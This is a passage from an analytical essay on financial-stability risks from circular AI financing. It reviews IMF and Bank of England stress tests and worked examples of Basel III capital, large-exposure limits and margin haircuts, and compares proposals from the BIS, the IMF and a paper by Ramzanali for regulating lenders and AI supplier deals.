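The IMF also ran a stress test of the world's banks. Vamvakidis and Wu report that banks with 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. They do not describe the scenario as an AI bust, but the result shows that some banks would have trouble absorbing a severe shock of any kind. It also suggests that the British result is a less reliable guide to banks elsewhere.

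### The November report and the calmer view

In July, the Bank of England described circular financing as one example of a fragile arrangement. In November, it described AI financing in general as "circular". It thought this financing was deepening connections across the global financial system and making it more likely that several weaknesses would cause trouble at once. But it found that the British system had been resilient and that the autumn's market swings had not spread far.

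Those swings were a mild test, since the S&P 500 fell only about a quarter as far as American shares do in the Bank's own scenario. The Bank is right that the swings did not spread much, but we can infer little from that about the effects of the larger fall.

In the United States, Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in October 2025 that the AI boom differed from the dotcom boom because the leading companies had real earnings. This is a good argument about Microsoft or Nvidia but a weaker one about OpenAI. The Federal Reserve's stability report the following month was more cautious, listing a turn in sentiment about AI among the risks its market contacts had raised. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, published a report that autumn on a different danger, financial firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers.

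At the other end of the debate, Ramzanali argues that an AI crash could look more like 2008 than 2000. Some of the evidence is strong. Ramzanali cites the economist Gita Gopinath's estimate that a fall on the dotcom scale could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. Other evidence is weaker, such as an analyst's claim that the AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dotcom one. The BIS economists compared actual investment with GDP, whereas the analyst used a theoretical measure of how far cheap credit has misdirected money. This difference explains much of the large gap between the two comparisons.

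The calmer view seems right about large British banks, but it is less certain for private credit funds and insurers, on which authorities have much less data. In 2026 the Bank of England was running a separate exercise to see how stress would spread through private markets, including how lenders' reactions would affect one another. That exercise should be more informative about the BIS's main worry than another test of banks alone.

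### Rules for lenders

The BIS's proposals are mainly about banks, funds and other financial firms. It begins with Basel III, an international agreement on bank safety that followed the 2008 crisis. Some countries have yet to implement it in full.

Basel III requires banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or capital, which can absorb losses. If a bank has to hold capital worth 10% of a $1 billion loan to a neocloud, its shareholders must provide $100 million. The shareholders would then bear a loss of $80 million, and depositors would be safe. The requirement would not stop the neocloud from accepting money from Nvidia and spending it on Nvidia's chips.

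One part of the Basel rules does deal with links between borrowers. A bank may not normally lend more than 25% of its core capital to one borrower or a group of connected borrowers. Two borrowers can count as connected if the failure of one would probably lead to the failure of the other, for example because the second gets most of its income from the first. Suppose a bank with $100 billion of core capital lends $15 billion to a lab and $15 billion to a neocloud that depends on the lab. Each loan is within the limit, but together they exceed it by $5 billion. The rule could be very useful for limiting banks' exposure to circular financing, provided that banks can find out which borrowers depend on each other.

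The BIS also wants non-banks to face standards comparable to those for banks when they take similar risks. Its suggestions include minimum haircuts on securities financing, in which an investor borrows cash and hands over shares or bonds as security. The haircut is the part of the security's value that the lender will not lend against. With a haircut of 2%, $100 of bonds can support a loan of $98. If E is the investor's own money and h is the haircut, the most it can hold is

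securities = E / h

A hedge fund with $1 million can therefore hold $50 million of bonds at a haircut of 2%. If frightened lenders raise the haircut to 10%, the fund can hold only $10 million and must sell the other $40 million. If a minimum haircut of 5% had been in force from the start, the fund could have held only $20 million and would need to sell $10 million. These figures ignore any fall in the bonds' price, which would make the sales larger.

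Minimum haircuts would limit the kind of forced selling by hedge funds that the Bank of England saw in the autumn. They would not stop a chip maker from buying a lab's shares with its own cash. They also would not normally apply to loans secured on chips or buildings, because chips and buildings are not securities.

The IMF's proposals address AI more directly. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend special capital requirements for banks' exposures to AI and private credit, and limits on how concentrated those exposures can become. Suppose regulators raised the capital required for a $1 billion AI loan from 10% to 15% of the loan. If shareholders expect a return 8 percentage points higher than the bank pays for its other funding, the extra $50 million costs the bank $4 million a year. It could recover that by charging the borrower 0.4 percentage points more. The extra capital would protect the bank,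 but the higher rate would probably not deter many neoclouds, and some would borrow from private funds instead.

| Proposal | Would it reach a deal between a chip maker and a lab? | Whom it would mainly affect |
|---|---|---|
| Full Basel III (BIS) | No | Banks that lend to either company |
| Minimum haircuts (BIS) | No | Investors who borrow against shares and bonds |
| Tighter liquidity rules for open-ended funds (BIS) | No | Funds whose investors can withdraw money |
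| More data on private credit (BIS) | No, though it could show who has lent to the lab | Private lenders and the banks behind them |
| Capital and concentration limits for AI lending (Vamvakidis and Wu) | Indirectly, through the cost of borrowing | Banks, then their borrowers |
| Curbs on circular equity financing (Ramzanali) | Yes | Suppliers and labs |

Authorities broadly agree that they need to see more of what non-banks are doing. The ECB called in May for a comprehensive response to non-banks' debts and liquidity problems, according to MLex's *Policy action needed on non-banks amid high financial stability risks, ECB says* (2026). In its April summary, the IMF asks countries to share data across borders and to run stress tests of non-banks as well as banks where they can.

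The authorities agree less about bank capital. The BIS wants governments to resist broad deregulation "under the umbrella of simplification". But in December 2025 the Bank of England announced plans to lower the capital banks must hold, in the same report in which it warned of a "sharp correction" in technology shares, as the BBC reported. It proposed further changes in July, including removing one buffer from banks' leverage requirements. The Bank argues that simpler buffers will be easier for banks to use in a crisis and will help them keep lending. That may be true, but a bank with less capital can absorb less in losses, and the Bank itself thinks the risks from AI are growing.

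### Rules for the deals themselves

Nvidia's guarantees expose a gap in the BIS's principle that similar risks should be treated similarly. A bank that guarantees a customer's rent has to hold capital in case it must pay, but Nvidia does not, because it is not a financial company. At a capital requirement of 10%, a bank with Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees would need $11.8 billion in capital. Nvidia earns that in less than three weeks at its latest rate of profit, so such a rule would hardly restrain it today. It might later if Nvidia kept adding guarantees and its profits fell.

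The BIS also complains that the terms of AI deals are poorly disclosed, but it does not propose that technology companies disclose more. It asks instead for data on private credit, borrowing by non-banks and their links with banks. Regulators could use those data to find out which funds had lent to a neocloud, but not how much of its income came from a lab that Nvidia partly owns. A simple rule could help more by requiring suppliers to report how much of their backlog comes from companies in which they own shares, and how much they have guaranteed for each large customer.

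In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Using information the commission had compelled the companies to provide, the staff found that the labs had committed to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. This strongly suggests that the investments and the purchases were parts of the same bargain, at least in those early deals. The staff were concerned about competition rather than financial stability.

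The SEC's investigation of Nvidia's accounting could uncover a broken rule, but a supplier can depend heavily on one lab without breaking any.

Ramzanali wants Congress to consider curbing circular equity financing directly, and to prepare legislation now for use after a crash. The paper also proposes separating AI models from data centres through a law modelled on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking in the United States. These proposals would cover the deals that the BIS's remedies do not.

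A ban or forced separation could also make some problems worse. Labs might replace the lost investment with loans, and separation could increase the number of contracts between labs and cloud companies. Disclosure seems a better first step than a ban, because it would help investors account for these connections in their valuations without pushing labs towards debt.

Ramzanali also argues that Congress should refuse to bail out AI companies and the financial firms that backed them, and that if the government does help, the public should get something in return, such as shares in the companies. Congress would find it easiest to refuse after a bust like the one in 2001, when shareholders bore most of the losses. It would be under much more pressure to provide a bailout if insurers or banks were close to failing.
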